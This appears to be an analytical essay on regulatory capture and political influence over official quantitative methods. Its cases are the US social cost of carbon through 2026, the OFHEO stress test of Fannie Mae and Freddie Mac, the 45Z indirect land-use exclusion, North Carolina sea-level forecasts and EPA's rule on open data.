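A ton of carbon dioxide warms the whole planet wherever it is emitted, so an agency has to decide whether to count harm outside the United States. In a 2019 rule on power plants, EPA counted only domestic harm and valued the harm from a ton at $8 with a 3% discount rate and $1 with a 7% rate. The earlier global figure at 3% was about $49 in the same year's dollars. Leaving out other countries removed roughly five-sixths of the value, and raising the discount rate to 7% removed seven-eighths of what was left.

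The case for domestic figures is that American regulators work for Americans. Hahn and Ritz point out that the government appears to judge defence, trade and monetary policy mainly by their effects on its own citizens, and they see no obvious reason to treat climate differently. The Institute for Policy Integrity replies that climate damage abroad also harms the United States through trade, disease and security, and that American emissions cuts encourage other countries to cut theirs, which benefits Americans.

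To illustrate the reciprocity argument, suppose six countries each suffer $8 of damage from every ton emitted anywhere, and preventing a ton costs $20. If each country counts only its own damage, none will act. If all six prevent a ton, each pays $20 and avoids $48 of damage. But a country that acts alone pays $20 to avoid $8, so the argument depends on whether the others would follow, which sceptics of the global figure doubt. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the Department of Energy had acted reasonably in using global estimates, but it did not hold that the department had to use them.

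A purely domestic figure is also hard to calculate. The Institute for Policy Integrity cites the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government, and several of the economists who built the models. All agreed that existing methods could not calculate a domestic figure accurately because they miss harm that spills over from abroad.

### The official figure from 2010 to 2026

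Before August 2009, each agency chose its own value for the social cost of carbon. For a ton emitted in 2007, EPA once used central values of $68 and $40, depending on the discount rate, and the Department of Energy once used $33. The Obama administration set up an interagency working group in 2009 to produce a single figure for all agencies.

| Period | Value of a ton | Method choices altered | Reason stated |
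|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $21 | Three models, global damage, central rate of 3% | Consistency between agencies |
| 2013–2016 | At least 50% higher in 2013; $51 by 2016 | Newer versions of the same models | Updated science and economics |
| 2017–2020 | $1 to $8 | Domestic damage only; rates of 7% and 3% | Consistency with the 2003 White House guidance |
| 2021 | About $51 | Return to the 2016 method, adjusted for inflation | Capturing the full cost, including damage abroad |
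| 2023 | $190 | New models; Ramsey discounting, central rate of 2% | Newer research and the National Academies' advice |
| 2025–2026 | No official value | White House tells agencies not to express climate damage in dollars | Uncertainty too great |

These headline figures use different emission years and price years, so they exaggerate some changes. A fairer comparison uses a ton emitted in 2030 and a 2.5% discount rate for every estimate. In 2020 prices, the working group's 2010 value was about $60, the 2021 value was $89 and EPA's 2023 value was $140. The figure more than doubled without any change in the headline rate, mostly because of new models and data. Lowering the rate to 1.5% had an even larger effect, raising EPA's 2023 value for the same ton from $140 to $380.

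The 2023 revision originated in a review that the working group had requested from the National Academies. In their January 2017 report, the Academies recommended a new modelling framework with separate parts for the economy, the climate, damages and discounting, so that specialists could improve each one. They also set criteria for future updates and listed the research each step needed. They called for a new approach to discounting because the 2003 guidance did not adequately address very long periods or uncertainty about the discount rate.

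Two months later President Trump disbanded the working group and ordered agencies to follow the 2003 guidance. EPA adopted most of the Academies' advice only in 2023, under President Biden, and the White House revised the guidance the same year to recommend a 2% discount rate for long-term effects and global damage. The Academies' method shaped official policy for little more than a year. On January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump disbanded the working group again, withdrew every estimate that drew on its work and restored the 2003 guidance.

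In May 2025 the White House's acting head of regulatory policy went further and told agencies that they would need to put climate damage into dollars in "few to none" of their decisions (Clark 2025, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*). The memo lists eight uncertainties, among them future economic growth, the right discount rate and whether human emissions are changing the climate at all. Clark also told agencies that they should not put a dollar value on emissions even where a court requires them to count the tons. *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (Chemnick 2025) reported that the guidance revoked the $190 figure.

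EPA applied this approach in February 2026, when it repealed all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. According to Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, the agency left out climate costs because it held that uncertainty in the estimates would swamp the small change in temperature from the repeal. EPA concluded that Americans would be up to $1 trillion better off over 25 years. Resources for the Future calculated that repealing the standards for cars and light trucks alone would cost at least $700 billion. Climate damage explains only part of the gap, because EPA also counted just the first two and a half years of each vehicle's fuel savings. Resources for the Future helped build GIVE and has a professional stake in the method, but anyone can check that EPA left out climate costs and later fuel savings.

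The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) compares EPA's 2024 and 2026 analyses of the vehicle standards. In 2024 EPA found that adopting the standards would produce a net benefit. In 2026 it found that repealing them would also produce a net benefit in three of its four scenarios. The two analyses are difficult to compare directly, and some of the change reflects new facts, such as lower expected fuel prices and the end of subsidies for electric cars.

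In September 2026 EPA also repealed most of the carbon standards for power plants, effective November 16. EPA (2026) estimates savings of up to $310 billion. *Environmental Protection Agency*, a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, cites an EPA estimate of $160 billion in present value at a 3% discount rate. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that has sued over the repeal, accuses EPA of reporting that $160 billion while hiding a $2.2 trillion cost (Hankins, Doniger and Levin, 2026, *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet*). As of December 2026, the federal government has no official social cost of carbon.

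### Two accusations of rigging

Frei and colleagues accuse the Biden administration of cherry-picking assumptions to raise the figure and justify rules it had already decided on. In a second Heritage study, *Social Cost of Carbon*, Gae and Dayaratna (2025) ran the same test on DSCIM, a model from the University of Chicago's Climate Impact Lab that EPA also used. Their results for a ton emitted in 2030, at EPA's central discount rate of 2%, show how much the other choices matter.

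| Assumption | GIVE | DSCIM |
|---|---|---|
| EPA's own assumptions, average result | $219 | $233 |
| Median result instead of the average | $184 | $160 |
| No damage counted after about 150 years | $127 | $81 |
| Low climate sensitivity (Christy and McNider) | $80 | $18 |

The estimate is sensitive to these choices, and it is uncomfortable that so much of it comes from damage more than 150 years away, which nobody can forecast well. But these tests are one-sided evidence of tuning, because every change in the table lowers the figure. Stopping the count after 150 years treats all later damage as zero. The low climate sensitivity comes from a single 2017 study, whereas EPA's median of 2.95°C lies well inside the range of 2°C to 5°C that Frei and colleagues themselves take from the UN's climate panel.

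The average is also the right summary for a cost-benefit analysis. If a ton has a 90% chance of doing $100 of harm and a 10% chance of doing $1,100, the median harm is $100 but the average is $200, so an insurer who charged the median would lose an average of $100 per ton.

One of Heritage's own results counts against its accusation of cherry-picking. With a constant 2% discount rate, the older and simpler method, the GIVE model produces an average of $697 for a ton emitted in 2020, compared with EPA's published figure of $190. An administration that wanted only the largest possible number could easily have gotten a bigger one. EPA's discounting also followed advice the National Academies had given four years before Biden took office, although the administration itself chose 2% as the central rate. To prove cherry-picking, Heritage would need evidence of why officials made their choices,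 such as a draft they rejected because its number was too low.

The Institute for Policy Integrity made the opposite accusation in 2018. It said the first Trump administration had manipulated the figure by counting only domestic damage and using a 7% discount rate, and had obscured about 98% of the expected damage. That percentage is right for the $1 estimate, but EPA also published an $8 estimate at a 3% rate, which leaves out about 84%. White House guidance from 2003 already included both the domestic scope and the 7% rate.

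The institute's case is stronger on timing. When the administration ordered agencies back to the 2003 guidance, the National Academies had just explained why that guidance handled long periods badly. Officials who wanted accuracy would have had to answer that criticism. But the institute goes beyond its evidence when it says that the 7% rate had no purpose except to obscure the costs, because Heritage's investment argument gives another reason for using it, whether or not that reason is a good one. The institute is not neutral either, since one of its founders, Richard Revesz, headed the White House regulatory office when it rewrote the guidance in 2023.

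Both accusations concern administrations that acted in public, under signed presidential orders. By Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, the changes therefore look more like open political choices than capture, and neither accusation shows that a company or campaign group obtained the number it wanted. However, the public heard mostly a technical explanation for the changes.

### Models as answer machines, and values as science

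The MIT economist Robert Pindyck argued in 2013 that integrated assessment models were close to useless for setting policy. He wrote that modellers could get almost any result they liked because they had great freedom in choosing inputs such as the discount rate, and because the damage functions had hardly any basis in theory or data. Heritage's tests partly support his argument, since changing one assumption lowers DSCIM's estimate from $233 to $18.

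Pindyck later asked experts directly about the chance of severe economic losses. Even after removing the outlying answers, he arrived at $80 to $100 a ton, well above the government's figure at the time. Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock, economists who had both served under Obama, defended the models in 2017. They argued that agencies need some value and that weak parts should be fixed through research and regular updating. The damage estimates have improved since Pindyck wrote, with GIVE and DSCIM both building them up sector by sector, but better data cannot settle the discount rate in the same way.

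The replies to Pindyck also apply to the 2025 memo, in which Clark argues that setting a very uncertain climate figure beside more concrete costs would mislead the public. But leaving the figure out gives the same total as assuming that the damage is zero, which is less plausible than almost any estimate the models produce. The reporter Lisa Friedman quotes the University of Chicago economist Michael Greenstone as saying that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy. The other costs in the analysis are also less concrete than Clark suggests. EPA's 2026 vehicle analysis depends on a forecast of fuel prices over decades, and Resources for the Future notes that the forecast did not account for the war with Iran.

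*Misunderstanding Models in Environmental and Public Health Regulation* (Wagner, Fisher and Pascual, 2010) offers an explanation of how officials can treat a model as fact and later stop using it. It argues that American law and policy treat models as "answer machines" that deliver decisive facts, when a model is really a simplified picture that helps people see connections and find out what they don't know. This misunderstanding lets participants in a dispute attack a model for strategic reasons, since any model looks fragile once somebody examines its assumptions. It may also lead officials to reject models outright when they discover that the answers are not decisive, a description that the 2025 memo fits closely.

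Wagner had made a related argument about toxic chemicals in 1995. Science can rarely determine how much exposure is safe enough, so an agency has to make a policy judgement. Agencies tend to present the whole decision as scientific, a practice she called the "science charade", because courts defer to technical expertise and because officials can then avoid blame for unpopular choices. The public loses the chance to argue about the policy judgement, on which its opinion should count.

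The social cost of carbon depends on at least two value judgements: how much weight to give people not yet born, and how much to give people in other countries. Neither party has been fully candid about them. The Biden administration justified its lower discount rates mainly with market data and recent research. The second Trump administration listed the choice of discount rate as a scientific uncertainty, although it openly put Americans' interests first in its order.

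Publishing results at several discount rates, as EPA did in 2023, helps readers see how much depends on that judgement. Letting them enter their own rate would help more, but they cannot easily do this with DSCIM because part of its damage function changes with the discount rate. When Gae and Dayaratna asked EPA for the code to recalculate that part, the agency declined and referred them to an outside research group that had run the estimates on high-performance computers.

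## A risk test written into statute: Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

American presidents could change the social cost of carbon by order because no statute fixed the method for calculating it. For Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies at the centre of American mortgage finance, Congress did fix much of the method. A 1992 law told their regulator to run a stress test, which is a calculation of whether an institution would survive a specified bad scenario, and set out the scenario's main features. The companies passed every quarter for six years and then collapsed in 2008. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the central part of the test to find out why it gave so little warning. (All three worked for the Federal Reserve, which now runs stress tests of its own on large banks.)

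Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought mortgages from banks and other lenders, which could then use the money to make new loans. They kept some of the mortgages and bundled most into securities for investors, guaranteeing to pay if the borrowers did not. They charged about 0.2% of the loan each year for this guarantee. By June 2008 the two companies held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages. They had private shareholders but a charter from Congress, and investors assumed that the government would rescue them. This let them borrow cheaply and gave their creditors little reason to worry about risk, so a regulator had to make sure that they held enough capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first.

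### What Congress fixed and what it left open

The 1992 Act created that regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and imposed two capital requirements. One was 2.5% of a company's assets plus 0.45% of the securities it guaranteed. The other was the capital a company would need to survive the stress test. Each company had to meet whichever was higher.

| Method choice | What the Act fixed | What OFHEO decided |
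|---|---|---|
| Length of the scenario | Ten years | Nothing |
| Interest rates | Two paths, with rates rising or falling by up to 6 percentage points; the worse result counts | How other interest rates follow |
| Mortgage losses | A "reasonable" relation to the worst losses on loans made over at least two years in adjoining states with at least 5% of the population | Loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984 |
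| House prices | Nothing separate from the loss benchmark | The path in Arkansas, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Texas from 1984 to 1993 |
| Default model | Nothing specific | The equations and the data behind them |
| New business | None, until at least 2005 | Whether to add it after that |
| Management and operations risk | An extra 30% of capital | Nothing |
| Openness | Public comment, and enough detail for anyone with the data to apply the test | Publication of every equation and parameter |

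The projected mortgage losses depended mostly on the default model. OFHEO fitted the model's equations to a sample of the companies' old loans. The equations estimated each loan's chance of default in any quarter from facts such as its age, its size relative to the value of the house, and the chance that the borrower now owed more than the house was worth. OFHEO then applied the equations to the companies' current mortgages, using the scenario's house prices and interest rates, and added up ten years of fees and losses.

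Small changes in predicted defaults can have a large effect on the result. Suppose a company guarantees $100 million of mortgages, and on average half of that amount is outstanding over the ten years. At 0.2% a year it collects $1 million in fees. If 4% of the loans default and each default costs a quarter of the loan, the company loses $1 million, breaks even and needs no capital for this risk. If 8% default, it loses $2 million and needs $1 million of capital, more than twice the $450,000 that the plain ratio demands. (The example leaves out discounting and the extra 30%.)

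### A late rule and a $3 billion amendment

Congress wanted the rule by the end of 1994. OFHEO, a new agency that had to start from nothing, issued it on September 13, 2001. The House Committee on Financial Services' *OFHEO Risk-Based Capital Stress Test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (2002), the record of a hearing, shows that within three months OFHEO had decided to amend the rule. The final notice, OFHEO's *Risk-Based Capital* (2002), changed how the test treated apartment buildings, the companies' future borrowing costs and "haircuts", which are deductions for the chance that an insurer or other business partner fails to pay what it owes.

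Richard Baker, who chaired the subcommittee, had asked OFHEO to run both versions on the same data from the end of 2001. Fannie Mae failed the original test by $600 million and passed the amended one by $2.4 billion. Baker said that either the test was invalid or politics had influenced the changes.

OFHEO's director, Armando Falcon, denied this. He said OFHEO did not have the data for that quarter when it chose the amendments, so it could not have designed them to produce a pass. The $3 billion reduction applied to the scenario with falling interest rates. In the scenario with rising rates, the same amendments raised Fannie Mae's requirement by $5 billion, and Falcon said he could not have known which scenario would decide the result. The result for Freddie Mac hardly changed.

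Falcon's answer is good, but it leaves a gap. OFHEO already had a working version of the computer program, and Fannie Mae, which sent a comment letter on the amendments, knew its own portfolio and could have estimated their effect. But nobody at the hearing produced evidence that the company had obtained a change in order to pass. Other interested parties also commented, including the National Association of Realtors, which wrote about the haircuts for mortgage insurers. The episode shows how much a few technical amendments could change the result of a test whose outline Congress had fixed, but it doesn't show who caused that change.

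### The one-in-500,000 estimate

In March 2002, the month of the amendments, Fannie Mae published a study it had commissioned from three economists on the new rule. One of them, Joseph Stiglitz, had won the Nobel Prize the year before. *Implications of the New Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Risk-based Capital Standard* (Stiglitz, Orszag and Orszag, 2002) assumed that OFHEO would enforce the test and that both companies would hold enough capital to pass it. On those assumptions, a company could fail only if something at least as bad as the stress scenario happened, so its chance of failing had to be smaller than the chance of the scenario.

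To estimate that chance, they used historical data to simulate millions of possible futures. Of three million simulations starting from recent conditions, 65 included a fall in interest rates as large as the one in the test, and none included a rise as large. The test's scenario was even less likely because it also required severe mortgage losses. They put its probability below one in 500,000, so guaranteeing $1 trillion of the companies' debt would cost the government less than $2 million on average. Fannie Mae's foreword compared the scenario to a "nuclear winter" and quoted the finding that the risk of default was "effectively zero".

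The scenario was probably extremely rare, but the conclusion does not follow. A company that passes the test can still fail in much milder conditions if the model understates the losses they would cause. Frame and colleagues point out that both companies became insolvent in 2008 even though the stress scenario had not occurred. Stiglitz and colleagues did warn that such rare events are hard to analyse and that weak enforcement would make their estimate too low. They allowed for a tenfold error, which would have raised the expected cost to about $20 million.

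The paper discloses Fannie Mae's funding on its first page, and the funding does not prove that the economists skewed their results. The study also came too late to shape most of the rule. It was more useful to Fannie Mae in a separate dispute over whether the government's implied backing cost the public anything, after the Congressional Budget Office had estimated the subsidy at $10.6 billion. Fannie Mae later removed the paper from its website, according to Econlib (2009).

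### What the test missed

Both companies passed the first official run in June 2002, when OFHEO (2002) called the test "state-of-the-art". On the figures they reported, they passed by a wide margin in all 24 quarters that the rule was in force. The stress test never required more capital than the plain ratio. From 2003 to 2007, for example, Freddie Mac's requirement under the stress test stayed below 2% of assets, while the ratio, with temporary surcharges, required between 3% and 4.5%. At the end of March 2008, when the fall in house prices was well under way, the test still showed both companies holding substantially more capital than they needed to survive ten bad years. On September 6 the government took control of both, and the Treasury eventually put $187.5 billion into them.

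The default model was badly out of date because OFHEO had fitted it to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never refitted it. Its errors were fairly small until 2006. By the end of 2007, about 2% of the companies' 30-year fixed-rate mortgages were defaulting within two years, while the model predicted about 0.5%. During the crisis, defaults were four to five times the predicted number.

Frame and colleagues traced much of the error to the effect of small down payments. In the older data, people who had borrowed more than 90% of a house's value were about four times as likely to default as those who had borrowed less than 60%. In data from 2001 to 2008, they were 16 times as likely.

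House prices fell by 11% from their peak in OFHEO's scenario and by 18% in the real crash. Frame and colleagues do not blame OFHEO for this difference, since nobody had recorded a national fall of that size before, and the costs of a test severe enough to rule out any failure might exceed its benefits. They do criticise the scenario's price path, which rose by 2% over the first ten quarters because OFHEO copied the regional price history quarter by quarter. Borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan, so the scenario was mild just when new loans were most at risk.

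To measure how much each fault mattered, Frame and colleagues reran the calculation for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. They used three versions of the default model: OFHEO's own, one with the same equations refitted every quarter to the latest seven years of loans, and one that was refitted in the same way but also included credit scores, loan documentation, local unemployment and county house prices. They ran each version with OFHEO's price scenario and with actual prices after 2006. The table shows when the estimated loss first exceeded 0.45% of the mortgages, the minimum capital for guarantees.

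| Default model | Date with OFHEO's price scenario | Estimated loss at the time of the rescue, same scenario | Date with the actual fall in prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Refitted every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% | Around the start of 2007 |
| Refitted, with added variables | Second quarter of 2007 | 3.7% | Third quarter of 2006 |

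The original model reached the danger threshold only in the quarter of the rescue. Refitting it would have given three more quarters of warning, and the added variables would have given another two. Most of the gain came from unemployment and county house prices. Credit scores and documentation, which feature in many accounts of the crisis, made little difference.

The dates in the last column need more caution, because nobody in 2006 could have used prices from 2007 and 2008. A regulator could have used its judgment to choose an equally harsh scenario, but would have had to defend that choice during a boom. An earlier warning also might not have prevented the damage. To raise a lot of capital quickly, the companies would have had to sell shares, raise their fees or buy fewer mortgages, and Frame and colleagues think the resulting squeeze on lending could have made the crisis worse.

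### The loans that nobody had made yet

Even the best version of the model gave no warning before 2006. Taken literally, its results imply that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital at all, which Frame and colleagues do not believe. They blame the assumption that the companies would take on no new business. The test covered only the mortgages a company already had on the day of the test, so a test run in 2005 could not count the companies' mortgages from 2006 and 2007, which made up more than half of those that defaulted in 2008.

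Congress had known that including new business could change the test's result. In a stress test the housing department ran in 1991, both companies survived a ten-year depression if they stopped buying mortgages and failed if they continued. The 1992 Act left new business out but let OFHEO's director add it from 2005, after two official reports on the question.

Both reports favoured leaving new business out of the test. GAO, Congress's audit office, argued in *OFHEO's Risk-Based Capital Stress Test* (2002) that including it would force OFHEO to guess how managers would behave in a crisis, and that the guess could decide whether a company passed. Including it would also make the test harder to replicate, and the law required the test to be replicable. The companies left new business out of their own long-term models, and the credit rating agencies left it out when they tested mortgage insurers.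 GAO advised OFHEO to control the risk through inspections and enforcement instead.

The Congressional Budget Office's *The New-Business Assumption in the Risk-Based Capital Rule* (2003) reached a similar view. It objected that the 1991 test had forced the companies to keep buying loss-making mortgages for up to ten years, whereas real managers would soon raise fees and tighten standards. New business would then probably be profitable and would reduce the capital requirement. The housing department had argued that managers would struggle to tell when a downturn had begun, and the loans of 2006 and 2007 suggest that the department was right on this point.

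The decision to leave new business out of the test looks more like an honest error than capture. It turned out badly, but two independent offices had publicly given technical reasons for it. Freddie Mac endorsed GAO's advice in writing, which could suggest that the assumption favoured the companies. But Fannie Mae's officials told GAO that counting new business, at the company's existing standards and fees, would lower its requirement. If they believed that, they would not have seen leaving it out as a favour.

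### Did the companies keep the model frozen?

Frame and colleagues see political influence behind OFHEO's failure to update the default model. Between 1998 and 2007, the two companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying, and their employees gave another $16.5 million to political campaigns. Fannie Mae ran more than 50 "partnership offices" around the country, often staffed by former congressional aides, and senior officials moved between government and the companies.

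OFHEO was weak by comparison. It could not raise the plain capital ratio, close a failed company or sue in its own name. Bank regulators are funded by fees from the banks, but OFHEO needed money from Congress every year. Falcon asked for permanent funding at the 2002 hearing. After OFHEO later investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, the agency's initial budget for 2005 withheld money until he was replaced.

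Any revision of the model would have needed public comment, clearance by other agencies and republication, and might have angered the companies' friends in Congress. Frame and colleagues argue that OFHEO's staff would therefore naturally have been reluctant to propose changes that hurt the companies. This is a reasonable inference, but they do not measure the influence. They cite no draft update that OFHEO dropped after a complaint, and no letter in which either company asked it not to change the equations. Their best evidence is the budget threat, which concerned accounting, not the model. The threat also followed an investigation in which OFHEO made Fannie Mae correct its accounts, so the agency was not too frightened to act at all.

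Their own reconstruction weakens the case a little further. Until late 2007, even a refitted model would have required less capital against these mortgages than the plain ratio already did. The companies would therefore have lost little, at least at first, if OFHEO had refitted the model in 2004. OFHEO also saw only small errors to correct, so neglect is enough to explain why it left the model alone in the early years.

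This case meets only part of Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture. The public interest is unusually clear, because the Act required that the companies be able to survive the scenario, and the method drifted away from that purpose. But the case lacks deliberate action by the companies that plausibly caused the drift. They probably helped to keep their regulator weak, and a weak regulator is less likely to maintain its model, but that connection is too loose to prove capture.

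### Does writing a method into law protect it?

The argument for fixing a method in law depends on several premises, and the OFHEO test bears on each of them.

Detailed statutes are meant to limit lobbying by leaving officials little discretion, and the parts of the test that Congress specified itself did stay fixed. The ten-year period, the interest-rate shocks and the extra 30% were the same in 2008 as in 1992. But Congress left the haircuts, the price path and the default model to OFHEO, and those choices were enough to move a company from failing to passing or to hide most of its losses.

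OFHEO amended the rule at least four times between 2002 and 2006, so revision was legally possible throughout. The slow, public procedures meant to stop interested parties from changing whatever the statute leaves open did not prevent these amendments. The last of them, the December 2006 *Risk-Based Capital Regulation Amendment*, was meant to make the calculation more accurate but left the old default equations in place. Procedure may also hold back a regulator more than an industry, because the agency could lose part of its budget over a change the companies oppose, whereas one they welcome only requires some paperwork. The record is too thin to show that this difference decided which amendments OFHEO made.

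OFHEO published the test's equations and released the computer code, but outsiders also needed the companies' confidential loan data to check the test for errors. Officials at the companies told GAO that outsiders already found the test hard to understand and replicate. Some critics also focused on interest-rate risk. A 2006 Cato Institute article, for example, called for a better stress test that would measure this risk accurately, but the companies lost most of their money on mortgage defaults.

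The default equations did their damage by staying the same while the loans changed, so the argument's weakest premise is that the danger lies in somebody changing the method. A model fitted to mortgages from 1979 to 1997 assumes, in effect, that later borrowers will behave like those borrowers. Once such a model is part of a published regulation, keeping it accurate takes a formal decision, and it can go out of date if the regulator does nothing. A company that gains from the outdated version therefore only needs the regulator to delay the update, and doesn't have to win an argument about mortgage statistics.

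The Act did not require OFHEO to keep the test's parameters fixed. It required a test that anyone with the data could apply, and an instruction to refit the equations every quarter to the latest seven years of loans is as specific as a list of fixed parameters. Frame and colleagues refit the equations this way. If OFHEO had written that instruction into the 2001 rule, each update would have been automatic, without a new proposal for anyone to oppose.

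This would have made capital requirements less predictable for the companies. OFHEO's acting director, Mark Kinsey, told Congress in 1999 that they had to be able to use the model to "anticipate what their capital requirements will be". Falcon promised in 2002 that the test would be "dynamic", with versions 2.0 and 3.0 to follow, but the default model was still in its first version when the government took over the companies.

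## Political orders about what an assessment may count

OFHEO's default model went out of date because nobody changed it. In other cases, elected officials order assessors to leave something out of a calculation or put something in. Voters elect legislators and presidents partly to direct agencies, so such an order may be democracy working as it should. It can also give an interested party a result it could not have won by arguing about the evidence.

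### Land use and the clean fuel tax credit

Section 45Z of the US tax code pays producers of clean road fuel up to $1.00 a gallon. The amount depends on the fuel's life-cycle emissions, meaning the greenhouse gases from every stage from production to use. For corn ethanol, these include those from growing and transporting the crop, running the distillery and delivering the fuel.

Ethanol also affects farms that never supply a distillery. When distilleries buy more corn, the price rises, and farmers somewhere plough up grassland or forest to grow more crops, which releases carbon from soil and plants. Nobody can trace a cleared field to a particular gallon of fuel, so analysts estimate this "indirect land-use change" by running an economic model with and without the extra demand, then multiplying the additional cropland by the carbon each type of land would release. Most of the carbon escapes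 at once, but the distillery keeps producing for years, so analysts must also choose how many years to spread the emissions over. Using 15 years instead of 30 doubles the land-use emissions counted per gallon.

In its 2007 energy law, Congress defined life-cycle emissions to include "significant indirect emissions such as significant emissions from land use changes", and section 45Z, which dates from 2022, borrows that definition. The Clean Air Task Force's *Properly accounting for indirect land use change* (2024) argued that this definition required the Treasury to count emissions from indirect land-use change. In July 2025 the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending law, barred assessors from counting them. Assessors could previously take them into account, according to the before-and-after table in Clifford Chance's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025).

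The official method, in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Guidelines To Determine Life Cycle Greenhouse Gas Emissions of Clean Transportation Fuel* (2026), makes the effect easy to calculate. If *e* is the fuel's emissions in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule of energy, then for a producer that meets the law's wage and apprenticeship rules

credit per gallon = $1.00 × (47.4 − *e*) / 47.4

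A fuel at or above 47.4 grams gets nothing. The table applies the department's illustrative figures for indirect effects to a hypothetical distillery with direct emissions of 40 grams. It leaves out rounding and the inflation adjustment.

| Corn ethanol, grams per megajoule | Made in 2025 | Made from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct emissions (assumed) | 40.00 | 40.00 |
| Indirect land-use change | 5.75 | Not counted |
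| Changes in livestock farming | −1.58 | −1.58 |
| Changes in other crops | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Total | 44.58 | 38.83 |
| Credit per gallon | 5.9 cents | 18.1 cents |

The credit triples although the distillery has changed nothing. On 100 million gallons a year, the owner gains about $12 million. A dirtier distillery with 45 grams of direct emissions would have received no credit under the old method and now gets 7.5 cents a gallon. Biodiesel from soybean oil gains more, about 25 cents a gallon, because its land-use figure is 11.9 grams. Fuel from used cooking oil gains nothing because it needs no farmland, so it had no land-use emissions to remove.

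The ethanol industry has a reasonable complaint about the old method. In comments on an earlier credit for aviation fuel, the Renewable Fuels Association, a trade group for ethanol producers, said that nobody can measure indirect emissions directly and that differences between models "dramatically influence the results". But this uncertainty means that estimates may be too low as well as too high. In *GREET underestimates indirect land use change* (2024), the Clean Air Task Force complained that the American model already set land-use emissions far below the values in the international aviation standard. Growth Energy, another ethanol group, argues in *Why GREET?* that corn takes up no more land than it has for decades, because yields have grown so much. But the right comparison is with the land that farmers would use today without ethanol, which might well be less than they use now, given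 the higher yields.

Uncertainty could justify a low figure or a range but, as with the social cost of carbon, it is a poor argument for zero. Both ethanol groups had earlier praised versions of the government's model, which estimated emissions from land use. When the Act passed, the Renewable Fuels Association (2025) welcomed a "zero ILUC penalty for corn ethanol" (ILUC is indirect land-use change) as bringing the rule into line with the evidence. The department's newest model run still puts emissions from land use at 5.75 grams.

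The exclusion is also selective. The Act keeps the livestock and other-crop figures, even though they come from the same economic model as the land-use figure and nobody can measure them directly either. For corn they add up to −1.17 grams, so indirect effects, which used to count against corn ethanol, now count slightly in its favour. The remaining indirect effects still count against canola.

The evidence about who wanted the exclusion is fairly good. congress.wiki's *Farmer First Fuel Incentives Act* records that Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas had proposed it in April 2025. The president of the Renewable Fuels Association told S&P Global that the group had pressed for favourable tax provisions "from the very beginning" of the budget process. In a statement carried by Fuels Market News, the American Coalition for Ethanol thanked its "Congressional champions" and listed the removal of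 land-use penalties among the improvements. The main biodiesel group also welcomed the exclusion, according to Oklahoma Farm Report's *Clean Fuels Welcomes Extensions and Improvements to §45Z Tax Incentive*.

This is a stronger case of capture than the mortgage stress test by Carpenter and Moss's standard. The law supplies a measure of the public interest, anyone can calculate the shift away from it, and organised beneficiaries worked for the bill. The case still lacks proof that Congress would have chosen differently without them. A senator from Kansas may want to help corn farmers even without lobbying, because the state grows a lot of corn. The recorded vote is weak evidence of what other legislators thought of the clause, because the clause was a small part of an enormous budget bill.

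Critics have estimated the cost of the credit but not of the exclusion alone. The Clean Air Task Force's *H.R. 1 expands 45Z clean fuel production credit for conventional biofuels* (2025) gives $25.7 billion over ten years as the expected cost to taxpayers of all the changes together, including a two-year extension. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025), a budget watchdog, objects that the looser method lets fuels from food crops qualify.

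### Sea-level rise in North Carolina

A legislature can also stop an agency from adopting a forecast. In 2010 scientists advising North Carolina's Coastal Resources Commission recommended that planners assume a sea-level rise of 39 inches by 2100. NC-20, a group representing coastal counties and businesses, objected that the figure was speculative and would hurt property values and development. A 2012 bill would have required state agencies to project the rise from historical rates alone, which implied about 8 inches.

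After national ridicule, legislators passed a milder law that barred the commission from setting a rate of sea-level rise for regulation until July 2016, required an updated scientific report in 2015 and let local governments use their own figures. A pause for better evidence is defensible when the number would restrict what people may build on their own land. But the commission then told its scientists to look only 30 years ahead, the length of a typical mortgage. Roads and houses last longer, and most of the rise in the original forecast would have come after those 30 years. The 30-year limit attracted far less ridicule than the original bill, although it could affect planning for longer.

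### Rules about which studies count

An order can regulate the evidence used in a calculation without changing the calculation itself. In January 2021, two weeks before President Trump left office, EPA published a rule on studies of how much harm a given dose of a pollutant does. The rule required officials writing major regulations to give greater weight to such studies if outsiders could obtain and check their data. The House of Representatives had passed stricter bills with the same aim since 2014, but the Senate never passed one.

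Companies may have to spend billions of dollars because of a single study, so it is fair to want someone outside the research team to check it. Other scientists have failed to reproduce many published findings in medicine and psychology. The EPA rule did not ban studies with confidential data, and the agency's head could grant exemptions.

The objection to favoring studies with open data is that evidence of harm to people often comes from medical records, which researchers have promised to keep private. Harvard's Six Cities study, which linked fine particles in the air to earlier death, depended on such records and helped to justify American limits on soot. Suppose two studies with private data find that a pollutant raises deaths by 6% and 8%, while one with open data finds 1%. Their average is 5%. If the open study counts double, the average falls to 4%, and if only the open study counts,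 the estimate is 1%. A rule about data access can therefore lower the official estimate of a pollutant's harm without mentioning the pollutant.

Independent researchers can check confidential data without making it public. In the 1990s an independent team got access to the confidential Six Cities data, and its reanalysis, published in 2000, largely confirmed the original result. If EPA wanted accuracy, it could have paid for more such reanalyses instead of discounting studies that relied on confidential data.

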